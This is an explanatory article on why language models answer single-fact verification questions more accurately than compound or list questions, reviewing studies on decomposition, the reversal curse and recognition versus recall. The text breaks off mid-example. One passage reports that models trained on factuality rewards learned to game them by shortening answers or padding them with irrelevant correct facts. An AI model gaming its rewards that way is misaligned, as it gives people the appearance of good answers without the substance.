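# Why language models answer simple verification questions more accurately than complex questions, and what this means for fact-checking by decomposition

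## Simple, compound and verification questions

How often a large language model gets facts wrong depends partly on how much a question asks for at once. A model may give a wrong date or birthplace in a list or an essay but the right one when asked for that fact alone. Fact-checking by decomposition relies on this difference. A person or a program splits an answer into small statements and checks each one separately.

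*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili et al., 2023) gives an example from the ChatGPT of that year. Asked to name some politicians born in New York, the model began its list with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. Of the three, only Trump was born there. When asked individually where Clinton and Bloomberg were born, the model correctly answered Chicago and Boston. Both still appeared on the list when the original request was reworded.

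### Where the answers come from

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training. The first stage, pretraining, makes the model better at predicting the next token in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns. A model has little chance of getting a person's birthday right unless the training text included it, since birthdays follow no pattern.

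A language model may not learn a fact that appears only once in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on the error rate of models after pretraining and before any further training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect such a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Each token also becomes part of the input for the next one. The fifth name in a list depends on the request and the four names before it, whereas the answer to "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", asked in a new conversation, depends only on that question. Kalai and colleagues caution against blaming this word-by-word procedure for false statements in general, at least on statistical grounds, because people also speak one word at a time and the bound above holds for any way of fitting a model to the distribution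 of text.

Researchers call this kind of answering "closed-book", and *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "parametric factuality" for a model's ability to recall facts directly from its parameters. The Clinton example is closed-book because the model had no page to consult for either answer. Many current systems instead run a web search or receive a document, and the model can copy a fact from the retrieved text that its parameters store poorly or not at all. A model can rank high on one ability and low on the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on one set of questions without search and on a different set with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second without search, at 63.2%, and thirteenth with it, at 63.9%.

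### Kinds of question

A simple question asks for one fact and has only one correct answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) presents SimpleQA, a test made up of 4,326 such questions. Its rules excluded "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct. The question had to specify which city or which company. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) likewise excludes requests to name "an important figure", because several names would be correct.

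Simple questions can be hard. SimpleQA includes the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the best model that Wei and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the whole set correctly. Short questions can also take several steps to answer. Haas and colleagues cleaned up SimpleQA and kept a question about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. A model that has not stored the age gap needs both birth dates and must subtract one from the other. Haas and colleagues labelled 7.3% of their questions as multi-step in this way.

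A compound question is one whose answer needs several facts. Four kinds recur in the research:

| Kind | Example | A simple question taken from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List | Who are some politicians who were born in Boston? | Where was this politician born? (once for each name given) |
| Many-part request | Discuss the Punic Wars, covering the dates of the first war, the total length of the wars, the two powers, the famous Carthaginian general and the animals he brought | When did the First Punic War occur? |
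| Long text | Tell me a bio of Mary I of England | In what year did Mary I become queen? |
| Chain of facts | What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse? | Who was Yoko Ono's spouse? |

With a many-part request, the user chooses the facts, so a researcher can ask for the same facts one at a time and compare the answers. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did this with 600 requests of five facts each, in a test they named SLAQ. The Punic Wars request is their example. With a list or a biography, the model chooses what to include and how much. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) collected biographies from ChatGPT that contained about 35 pieces of information on average, none of which the user had asked for by name.

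A chained question links two facts through a bridge entity, a middle answer that the question doesn't state. Cheng and colleagues created the question about Yoko Ono's spouse by rewriting a simple one, "What is the birthplace of John Lennon". Lennon is now the bridge entity, and the model has to identify him as Ono's spouse before it can use his birthplace. Models sometimes fail at this even when they answer each link correctly on its own. The compositionality gap is the share of chained questions a model answers wrongly among those whose separate facts it gets right. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) credits Press and colleagues with documenting this gap in the GPT-3 family in 2022.

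A verification question is a simple question that someone, or the model itself, writes to test one statement in an answer already given. An example is "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" This question reverses the original request, which gave a city and asked for people, so it is not a part of that request. In practice, verification questions are not always simple. To check a sentence dating the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest asking when the war started and ended, which is strictly two facts.

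To check a longer text, a checker first needs to identify its statements. Decomposition means splitting a question into simpler questions, or a text into sub-claims that can each be checked on their own. A sub-claim that can't usefully be split further is an atomic fact, which Min and colleagues define as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. They rejected the ordinary sentence as too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed pieces that Wikipedia supported with pieces that it did not.

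### Two meanings of "less accurate"

The claim that models are less accurate on compound questions can mean that the whole answer is more likely to contain an error, or that each fact in it is less likely to be right. The first follows from arithmetic and would hold for any fallible source, including a person or a reference book.

Suppose a model gets each fact right with probability *p*, and that its errors are independent, so that a mistake on one fact makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. Then the probability that all *n* facts are right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For five facts at 90% each:

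0.9⁵ = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

So 41% of the five-fact answers contain at least one error, even though the model's accuracy on each fact is unchanged. With 35 facts, about as many as in a ChatGPT biography, only 2.5% of answers would be free of error. A model would need to be 98.6% accurate on each fact to write 50 facts without a mistake half the time.

Independence is an idealization. The share of error-free five-fact answers would be 90% if errors always occurred together in the same answers, and 50% if no two errors ever occurred in the same answer. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that errors in real answers cluster to some extent, which raises the share of error-free answers above what the formula gives. The average is 4.5 correct facts out of five in every case.

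Grading an answer as a whole hides what share of its facts are correct. Min and colleagues compare two biographies, one with two thirds of its atomic facts supported and the other with a tenth. Both score zero if the grader requires every fact to be supported.

Only the second meaning needs an explanation. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measure it by marking each fact twice, once in the model's answer to a simple question and once in its long answer. The short-long gap is the share of facts correct in the simple answers minus the share correct in the long answers. A model that gets 90% of facts right in both settings has a gap of zero, even if many of its long answers contain a mistake. Nearly all of the 16 models they tested had a gap above zero.

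Marking both answers also separates two kinds of failure. If both are wrong, the model probably never stored the fact properly, which Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call a knowledge gap. If the short answer is right and the long one wrong, the model could retrieve the fact but failed to do so in the long answer. Asking again can help only with the second kind of failure.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that the share of correct statements in biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. This is weaker evidence because a 500-word biography contains facts that a 100-word one leaves out, and the extra facts may be more obscure. A fair comparison has to use the same facts. The Clinton example does, but it is a single case, and a model that picks its tokens partly at random can get a fact wrong once and right the next time by luck.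 Luck is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one, because the model gave the same two wrong names again after the request was reworded.

### Precision and recall

When the model chooses what to include, there is no fixed list of facts to mark, and researchers use two other measures. Factual precision is the share of the statements in an answer that are correct or supported by evidence:

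factual precision = supported statements ÷ all statements in the answer

Min and colleagues compute this score for each answer and average the scores, excluding cases where the model declines to respond. They define "supported" relative to a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia, so a true statement that the source omits counts against the model.

Factual recall is the share of the relevant facts that the answer covers:

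factual recall = relevant facts covered ÷ all relevant facts

The denominator is hard to determine because someone has to decide what a good answer should have contained. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) retrieve documents on the topic, extract atomic facts from them, and have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the subject. The highest-rated facts form the reference list.

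An answer can gain precision by including fewer statements. Suppose a topic has 20 relevant facts, and an answer makes ten statements, eight of them correct and on the list. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Keeping only the two safest statements, both correct, raises precision to 100% and lowers recall to 10%, without any change to the model. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that scores well on precision but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen, arguably the most important part of her life.

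Training can have the same effect. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model rewarded only for factual accuracy learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers, because an answer with one correct fact earns the same perfect score as an answer with 50 and is far easier to get right. When detail was rewarded too, a model could raise its score by adding correct but irrelevant facts. In one of their early experiments, a model asked who Leon Wildes is identified him as an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

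Declining to answer has a similar effect on simple questions. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, its o4-mini model answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and gave no specific answer to the rest. The two models have about the same accuracy over all questions, but over the questions each attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time and o4-mini 24%.

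Longer answers do not consistently have higher recall and lower precision. Jafari and colleagues saw this tradeoff clearly only in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the wordiest of their six models. GPT-4o-mini nearly matched its recall on one set of prompts, with far fewer statements and the highest precision of the six. Still, a method that deletes doubtful statements will raise precision almost automatically, so its results mean little without a count of the correct statements it also deleted.

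If a model gets a fact wrong in a long answer but right when asked about that fact alone, it already had the fact stored in some form when it wrote the long answer. This suggests that a model can correct some of its own mistakes, without any outside source, if someone breaks the question into smaller ones.

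## How large the gap is

In the fullest set of published figures, eight of ten models were three to seven percentage points more accurate when they answered questions one at a time than when they answered the same questions together. The 2023 paper that introduced Chain-of-Verification, in which a model drafts an answer and then checks it with its own questions, reports a much larger difference, 17% against 70%, but those two percentages do not cover the same facts.

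### The 17% and the 70%

Dhuliawala and colleagues gave 56 list questions to Llama 65B, a Meta model. Each question followed the pattern "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with other professions and cities filled in. The correct answers came from Wikidata, a public database, which typically held about 600 names per question. The model offered far fewer. Its average list had 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones, so its precision was:

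0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 2.95) ≈ 0.17

Over all 56 questions, the model gave about 33 correct names and 165 wrong ones. It correctly answered about 70% of the verification questions about those names.

As in the Clinton example, the verification question reverses the original request, and a model can often recall a fact in one direction but not the other. The gap therefore does not show that asking for facts one at a time makes a model four times as accurate.

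List precision also depends on how many names the model gives. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested a second model, Llama 2 70B Chat, with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step". With the instruction, the average list grew from 4.5 names to 9.7 and precision fell from 12% to 8%, even though the number of correct names rose slightly. The model's stored knowledge was the same in both runs. This effect does not arise with a verification question, which does not call for a list.

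The scoring also differs. A name counts as correct only if Wikidata lists that person under both the profession and the city. A lawyer from Boston is therefore a wrong answer to the question about politicians, even if the model knows where the lawyer was born. The paper doesn't say how it scored the answers behind the 70% figure, so it is unclear whether "Massachusetts" would count as a correct birthplace.

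The figures do support a narrower claim, that when asked about each person alone, the model answered correctly for at least 64% of the people it had wrongly listed. This assumes that each of the 198 names got one verification question, in which case the model answered about 139 correctly. Even if those included all 33 correct names, the other 106 correct answers were about the 165 wrong names. The pattern is the same as in the Clinton example, but the figures cover only one model and one type of question.

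### The same facts, singly and together

SLAQ tests the same facts in short and long questions. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues chose 600 English Wikipedia articles from 15 categories, including algebra, astronomy, theology and telecommunications. Half were among the most viewed pages and half among the least viewed. An OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, read each article and wrote five short questions (3,000 in all) with answers of under ten words, plus one long question listing the same five points. The researchers checked every item by hand and found errors in about 2% of them.

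They then tested 16 open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models always output the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was used to grade every answer against the reference answer. On a sample of 50 topics, its judgments matched a human marker's on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of the facts in long answers.

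Each fact *k* gets two marks. *Sₖ* is 1 if the short answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *Lₖ* is the same for the long answer. For *N* facts, the four scores are:

- short accuracy = sum of all *Sₖ* ÷ *N*
- long accuracy = sum of all *Lₖ* ÷ *N*
- agreement = number of facts where *Sₖ* = *Lₖ* ÷ *N*
- signed agreement = (number right both times − number wrong both times) ÷ *N*

Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, even if the answers themselves differ. The First Punic War lasted from 264 to 241 BCE. If a model answers "264 to 243 BCE" to the short question and "264 to 241 AD" in the long answer, the two count as agreeing because both are wrong.

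Here is an invented example with 100 facts:

| | Long answer right | Long answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short answer right | 32 | 16 |
| Short answer wrong | 9 | 43 |

Short accuracy is 48% and long accuracy is 41%, a gap of 7 points. The short and long answers are both correct in 32% of cases and both wrong in 43%, so agreement is 75% and signed agreement is (32 − 43) ÷ 100, or −0.11.

Short accuracy was higher than long accuracy in 14 of the 16 models. The exceptions were the two smallest, Gemma-3 1B and Llama-3 1B, which had very low accuracy in both formats. Most models scored between 30% and 50% in each format. Agreement between the formats was 73% to 78% for nearly every model, so only one of the two answers was correct for about a quarter of the facts, and it was usually the short one.

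Obaid ul Islam and colleagues show each model's accuracy in a bar chart without listing the numbers, but the agreement rate still limits how large the gap can be. A model with 75% agreement can have a gap of at most 25 points, which it reaches only if the short answer is correct in every disagreement.

Agreement of 75% is well above chance. In the invented example, two unrelated sets of answers with the same accuracies would agree on 50% of facts. The real models' agreement was much higher than that, so whether a model gets a fact right depends a great deal on the fact itself and not only on the format. High agreement doesn't imply high accuracy, though, since a model that got every fact wrong in both formats would have 100% agreement.

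Signed agreement is meant to deal with this problem. It ranged from −0.01 to −0.51, which means that every model was wrong both times more often than it was right both times. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues treat this as their most critical finding. However, it adds nothing to the two accuracies. For any fact, *Sₖ* + *Lₖ* − 1 equals 1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. It follows that:

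signed agreement = short accuracy + long accuracy − 1

A negative value therefore means only that the two accuracies average less than 50%. Easier questions or better models would make it positive.

If agreement is at least 73% and signed agreement is negative, then at least 36.5% of facts were wrong both times, and at most 27% were right only in the short answer. So for at least 57% of the errors in the long answers, the short answer was also wrong, and asking again could have corrected at most 43%. In contrast, Llama 65B had a correct answer about at least 64% of the wrong names in its lists. Part of the difference may be that a list question lets a model name people it knows a lot about but who don't fit the request.

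### Omissions, wording and grading

Several features of SLAQ could make the gap look larger than it is. One is that the judge is instructed to mark a fact wrong if the long answer never addresses it. A model that skipped one fact in twenty could therefore lose up to five percentage points of long accuracy without stating anything false. Omissions and false statements both fail a user who wanted the fact, but a fact-checker can only check statements the answer contains. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were omissions.

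The two prompts also differ. The short one names the topic and requests a "factual single sentence response". The long one omits the word "factual" and tells the model to answer everything in the question clearly and concisely. This difference may matter little, but the experiment has no run with matching instructions to test it.

The judge also followed slightly different rules for short and long answers. Only the instructions for long answers told it to lean towards "wrong" when a fact is merely implied. The judge disagreed with the human marker on 8% of short answers and about 5% of long ones, and the paper does not report in which direction. Errors of that size could create or hide a gap of a few points.

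Chance is a smaller concern. With 3,000 facts and marks that differ on a quarter of them, the margin of error on the gap is about two points either way, or somewhat more because facts on the same topic are related. Nobody asked the short questions again in different words, so some of the changed marks may come from rewording alone. Rewording should turn right answers wrong about as often as it turns wrong answers right, which would lower agreement but leave the gap about the same.

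All 16 models were tested with the same questions, prompts and judge. If any of these favours short answers, it does so for every model, so the 14 positive results out of 16 are not independent confirmations. A separate test with different questions and a different judge is better evidence.

### Larger models

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test. The paper mainly studies whether models admit uncertainty, but it also compares their accuracy on short questions and long requests, using Wikidata facts about 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. A typical long request asks for a paragraph introducing the film *V for Vendetta*, including its running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Each point also has its own short question. Both prompts tell the model to say when it is unsure.

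Their measure of accuracy leaves out the answers in which the model expressed uncertainty:

accuracy = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

| Model | Short accuracy (%) | Long accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7 | 75.3 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 78.6 | 73.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75.2 | 70.2 | 5.0 |
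| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.9 | 66.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 68.9 | 63.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 63.3 | 58.0 | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8 | 52.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 47.8 | 48.7 | −0.9 |

The average gap is 5.4 points, and it doesn't shrink as models grow. Llama-3's gap is about five points at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4's gap is larger than GPT-3.5's. The one model without a gap, Qwen2 7B, is also the least accurate, like the two exceptions in SLAQ. When a model gets few facts right even in short answers, its accuracy can't fall much further in long ones.

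The table also confirms that not all language models have negative signed agreement. For GPT-4, short accuracy plus long accuracy minus 1 is about +0.61. This figure is approximate because some answers were left out, but GPT-4 was clearly right both times far more often than it was wrong both times.

The largest gap is also the least secure. Yang and colleagues asked each short question five extra times and classed a fact as "known" if at least one answer was right. They then report the share of known facts that the model stated correctly, the share of unknown facts on which it expressed uncertainty, and a combined score. If *K* is the share of facts that are known, then:

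combined score = *K* × (known facts stated correctly) + (1 − *K*) × (unknown facts marked uncertain)

*K* should come out the same in both formats, since it depends only on the five extra answers. For eight of the models, the two values agree to within about 1.5 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *K* is 75% of the facts when calculated from the long-answer scores and 87% when calculated from the short-answer scores. For DeepSeek-Chat, the figures are 74% and 80%. The long and short results for these two models may not cover the same facts, in which case Claude's 11-point gap is partly due to a difference in difficulty.

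UNCLE shares a weakness with SLAQ in that both count a fact missing from the long answer as wrong. UNCLE's judge, GPT-4o, misjudged 5% of long answers and 3% of short ones in a check of 100 samples. Yang and colleagues suggest that short answers are more accurate because each question has a narrower scope, but they did not test this.

Leaving out uncertain answers makes little difference in the table, because no model expressed uncertainty on more than 6% of the facts it didn't know. It can make a great difference for a model trained to admit uncertainty. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B to do this, using long answers as training examples. Its accuracy rose to 79.3% on short answers and fell to 51.5% on long ones, so the gap grew from 5 points to 28. The trained model expressed uncertainty on 71% of unknown facts in short answers but only 41% in long ones, so it withheld more of its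 bad guesses in short answers. Of the facts it knew, it stated 61.0% correctly in short answers and 57.6% in long ones, a difference of 3.4 points. Two models with equally reliable recall can therefore have very different gaps if one declines to answer more often.

### Frontier models

Everything in the table above dates from 2024 or earlier. No matched closed-book comparison appears to exist for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026, so the size of their short-long gap is unknown. There is some reason to expect a gap, since it did not shrink with model size in UNCLE. SLAQ also found a gap in versions of Qwen-3 that reason before they answer, although these were small models.

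Researchers have measured how well newer models answer short questions. Haas and colleagues tested 13 models in September 2025 on SimpleQA Verified, their 1,000-question revision of SimpleQA, without search. These are some of the results:

| Model | Correct, all questions (%) | Attempted (%) | Correct, attempted questions (%) | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 98.9 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
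| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 94.6 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 97.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 35.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 40.4 | 42.8 | 24.6 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two "correct" columns, a type of average that stays close to the lower number. Claude Opus 4 answered barely a third of the questions, but when it answered, it was right about as often as GPT-5.

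These percentages are a poor guide to accuracy on everyday questions, because the test questions were selected to be hard. Wei and colleagues included a question in the original SimpleQA only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Haas and colleagues then removed duplicates and faulty questions. This made the test easier, so they favoured questions that three leading models had failed. Cheng and colleagues also filtered their 2,104 closed-book questions for difficulty, using a set of open models. When Haas and colleagues allowed models to use tools such as search, scores were nearly perfect.

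Haas and colleagues note that current models often add details nobody asked for when answering short questions, and their grader ignores these. Asked who was governor of Assam between two dates in 1949, one model correctly named Sri Prakasa, then added that his term lasted until 1950. Only the name counts towards the score, but in a long answer a checker would treat the date as another statement to verify. In 2024, Wei and colleagues called it an open question whether models that do well on short questions also write accurate long answers.

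*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of short questions, suggests that frontier models can fail to retrieve many facts they have stored. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the study gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, typically about 100 words, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed this test for 95% to 98% of the facts. To count as *knowing* a fact, a model also had to answer four separate questions about it without the article, getting each one right in most of eight attempts. Without time to reason, the frontier models failed this second test for 25% to 33% of the facts.

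Failing any one of the four questions is enough to count, and two of them reverse the direction of the fact, so that figure is not an error rate for single questions. But it does mean that a model can fail a simple question about a fact it has stored. About 100 words of accurate context helped the models recall the fact, so longer text is not harmful in itself. In a long answer, however, most of the preceding text is the model's own and may contain mistakes. Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. A reasoning model might therefore recall each fact before writing a long answer, which would narrow the gap, but the study covers only short answers.

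List questions remain hard for language models. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models without search on 9,045 questions, each with three to ten correct items, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular award within a range of years. Without extended reasoning, the best model had an F1 score below 37%. F1 combines precision and recall, so both missing and invented items lower the score, and formatting errors can lower it too. Scores were much higher when the models were given the relevant Wikipedia page, so their main difficulty was remembering the items, not arranging them in a list.

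The difference between 37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.6% on SimpleQA Verified doesn't measure the short-long gap, because the models, facts and scoring rules all differ. ListQA concentrates on events from 2017 to 2024, which are likely to appear less often in training text. A proper comparison would turn each list item into a short question and give both versions to the same model. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did not include this comparison.

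*ChronoDossier* (2026) compares simple and compound questions more directly, but the models had documents to read. The test has 395 questions about one fact and 125 about two, covering fictional or constructed personas. With the full documents, a GPT model passed 93.9% of the one-fact questions and 86.4% of the two-fact questions. A Claude Sonnet model passed 90.4% and 83.2%, and a Gemma model passed 90.6% and 77.6%.

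Independent errors would explain most of this difference. The GPT model passed 93.9% of one-fact questions, so if both facts must be right, it should pass 0.939², or 88%, of two-fact questions. Its actual score was less than two points lower. Sonnet scored slightly above its predicted 82%. Only Gemma fell clearly short, with 77.6% against a predicted 82%. When the models received only retrieved extracts, the GPT and Sonnet results were again within two points of the prediction, and Gemma's was about six points below it. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions cover different facts, but it gives little sign that asking for two facts together made either one harder for the GPT and Sonnet models to get right.

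## Listing items versus checking one item

The questions "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" and "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" depend on the same fact, but the list question starts from the city and the verification question starts from the person. Texts usually name the person before the birthplace, so a model that learns by predicting the next word gets more practice at predicting "Boston" after "Bloomberg" than "Bloomberg" after "Boston".

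The list question also has many right answers. A database program would go through every politician and keep those born in Boston. A language model instead produces names that are likely to follow the request, and any strong tie to politics and the city can make a name likely. Hillary Clinton was a senator for New York and Bloomberg was mayor of New York City. This may be why ChatGPT listed both as born in New York City, although Dhuliawala and colleagues did not test the idea.

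Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, traced what happens inside models when they list items such as the cities of a country. For each new item, the model first raised the probability of all the answers, then lowered the probability of those it had already given. A question about one person's birthplace requires recalling only one answer, so the model has no earlier answers to suppress.

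### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model's recall of a fact depends on the order in which the fact is stated. They invented celebrities that no model could have read about and wrote sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 facts the name always came first, and for another 30 the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. They trained GPT-3 further on these sentences and then asked about each fact in both directions.

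| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order (% correct) | Question in the reverse order (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder than a name to reproduce word for word. In the reverse direction, from description to name, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the set. Larger models, a different model family and more training sentences did not help. Neither did adding other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed.

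The same pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it could not name her son. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child in each pair, GPT-4 succeeded for 33%, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. It had already named the parent in all 1,573 pairs, so the drop on the same facts is from 100% to 33%, not from 79% to 33%.

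This second experiment is less conclusive than the first because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 may also have refused to answer some questions because it was trained to protect privacy. Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Llama 65B, the model in the Wikidata list test, belongs to this family.

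*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation. A model computes the probability of a text as a product, with one factor for each token:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Each factor is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington therefore raises the probability of the film title given her name, but does not directly raise the probability of her name given the title. GPT-4 can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, so the problem lies in how the model stores the fact, not in its logic.

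More training text alone does not remove the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to Zipf's law, under which a few things come up very often and most come up rarely, so a rare fact may occur in only one order however large the collection. The paper's remedy is to train on every text a second time with the words in reverse order, keeping names intact. Such remedies may not teach the model a single fact that it can recall in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that models improved at recalling facts in reverse only when training explicitly made them predict the entity they would otherwise start from. The models' internal states then appeared to store the two directions as separate entries.

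In frontier models the effect is much smaller but still present. Calderon and colleagues took facts that each model had stored and asked about them in the order of the Wikipedia text and in reverse. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original order and 74% in reverse. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse. Reasoning before answering cut GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. The drop is probably much smaller than in 2023 partly because other texts give many Wikipedia facts in the opposite order, whereas the facts about invented celebrities appeared in only one order.

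The nine-point difference estimates the effect of direction alone, since each of these reverse questions has a single right answer. A list question also requires finding many names. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) concluded from controlled experiments that language models cannot search their knowledge in reverse at all and so cannot serve as databases. GPT-5's score of 74% shows that this conclusion is too strong for single facts, but the low scores on ListQA suggest that it has held up better for lists.

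### Producing and recognising an answer

When Calderon and colleagues also put the reverse questions in multiple-choice form, the models could pick out names that they could not produce. They no longer did worse on the reverse questions than on the direct ones: nine of the 13 models did better, and the other four did about equally well on both.

People similarly find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it. To produce an answer, a language model has to select one sequence of tokens from an enormous number of possible sequences, and an error at any token can make the answer wrong. To judge a supplied answer, it only has to choose between "yes" and "no". Because a guess is more likely to be right in the second task, the two accuracies need to be corrected for guessing before anyone compares them.

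Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, supply figures for such a comparison. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. Shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average of 84%. Suppose that it recognised a share *k* of the scores and flipped a coin for the rest:

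*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2 = 0.84, so *k* = 0.68

By this estimate, GPT 5.4 recognised about 68% of the scores and could produce 50%. That advantage of about 18 percentage points is roughly half the 34-point gap between 84% and 50%.

To find the source of this difference, Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed quickly, while their ability to recognise them faded more slowly. This suggests three levels of exposure. With very little text about a fact, a model can neither produce nor recognise it. With more, it can only recognise it, and with enough, it can do both. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash fitted this pattern on real data. They reached the third level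 earliest for closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, later for basketball scores and never for winning lottery numbers.

Recognition also has weaknesses. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version during training, models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Frontier models made a related mistake when asked whether a song had held a certain rank on the American singles chart in a certain week. They were worse at rejecting the song that held that rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

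"Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is easier because it goes from the person to the birthplace and asks for a single answer. The advantage of recognition does not explain this example, because the question offers no answer to accept or reject, and the model still has to produce "Chicago".

### From judging validity to generating statements

Kalai and colleagues prove a general relation between producing statements and judging them. Their intuition is that a model which avoids false statements has, in effect, judged each possible statement as valid or not. If it can't tell valid statements from errors, it will generate some of the errors. They assume training text without any false statements and divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The result is:

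err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*| ÷ |*E*| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the error rate on a sorting test named Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements are valid and occur as often as in the training distribution. The other half are random picks from *E*. A statement counts as "valid" if the model would generate it with a probability above 1 ÷ |*E*|, and as an "error" otherwise.
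- **|*V*| ÷ |*E*|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors.
- **δ** concerns the statements that the sorting rule labels valid. It is the difference, ignoring the sign, between the total probability the model gives them and their total probability in the training distribution. A small δ means that the model is well calibrated in this respect.

Suppose each statement gives a birthday for one of 1,000 people, who come up equally often. With 365 possible dates, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. Suppose also that the model has learned 600 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all dates for the other 400 people.

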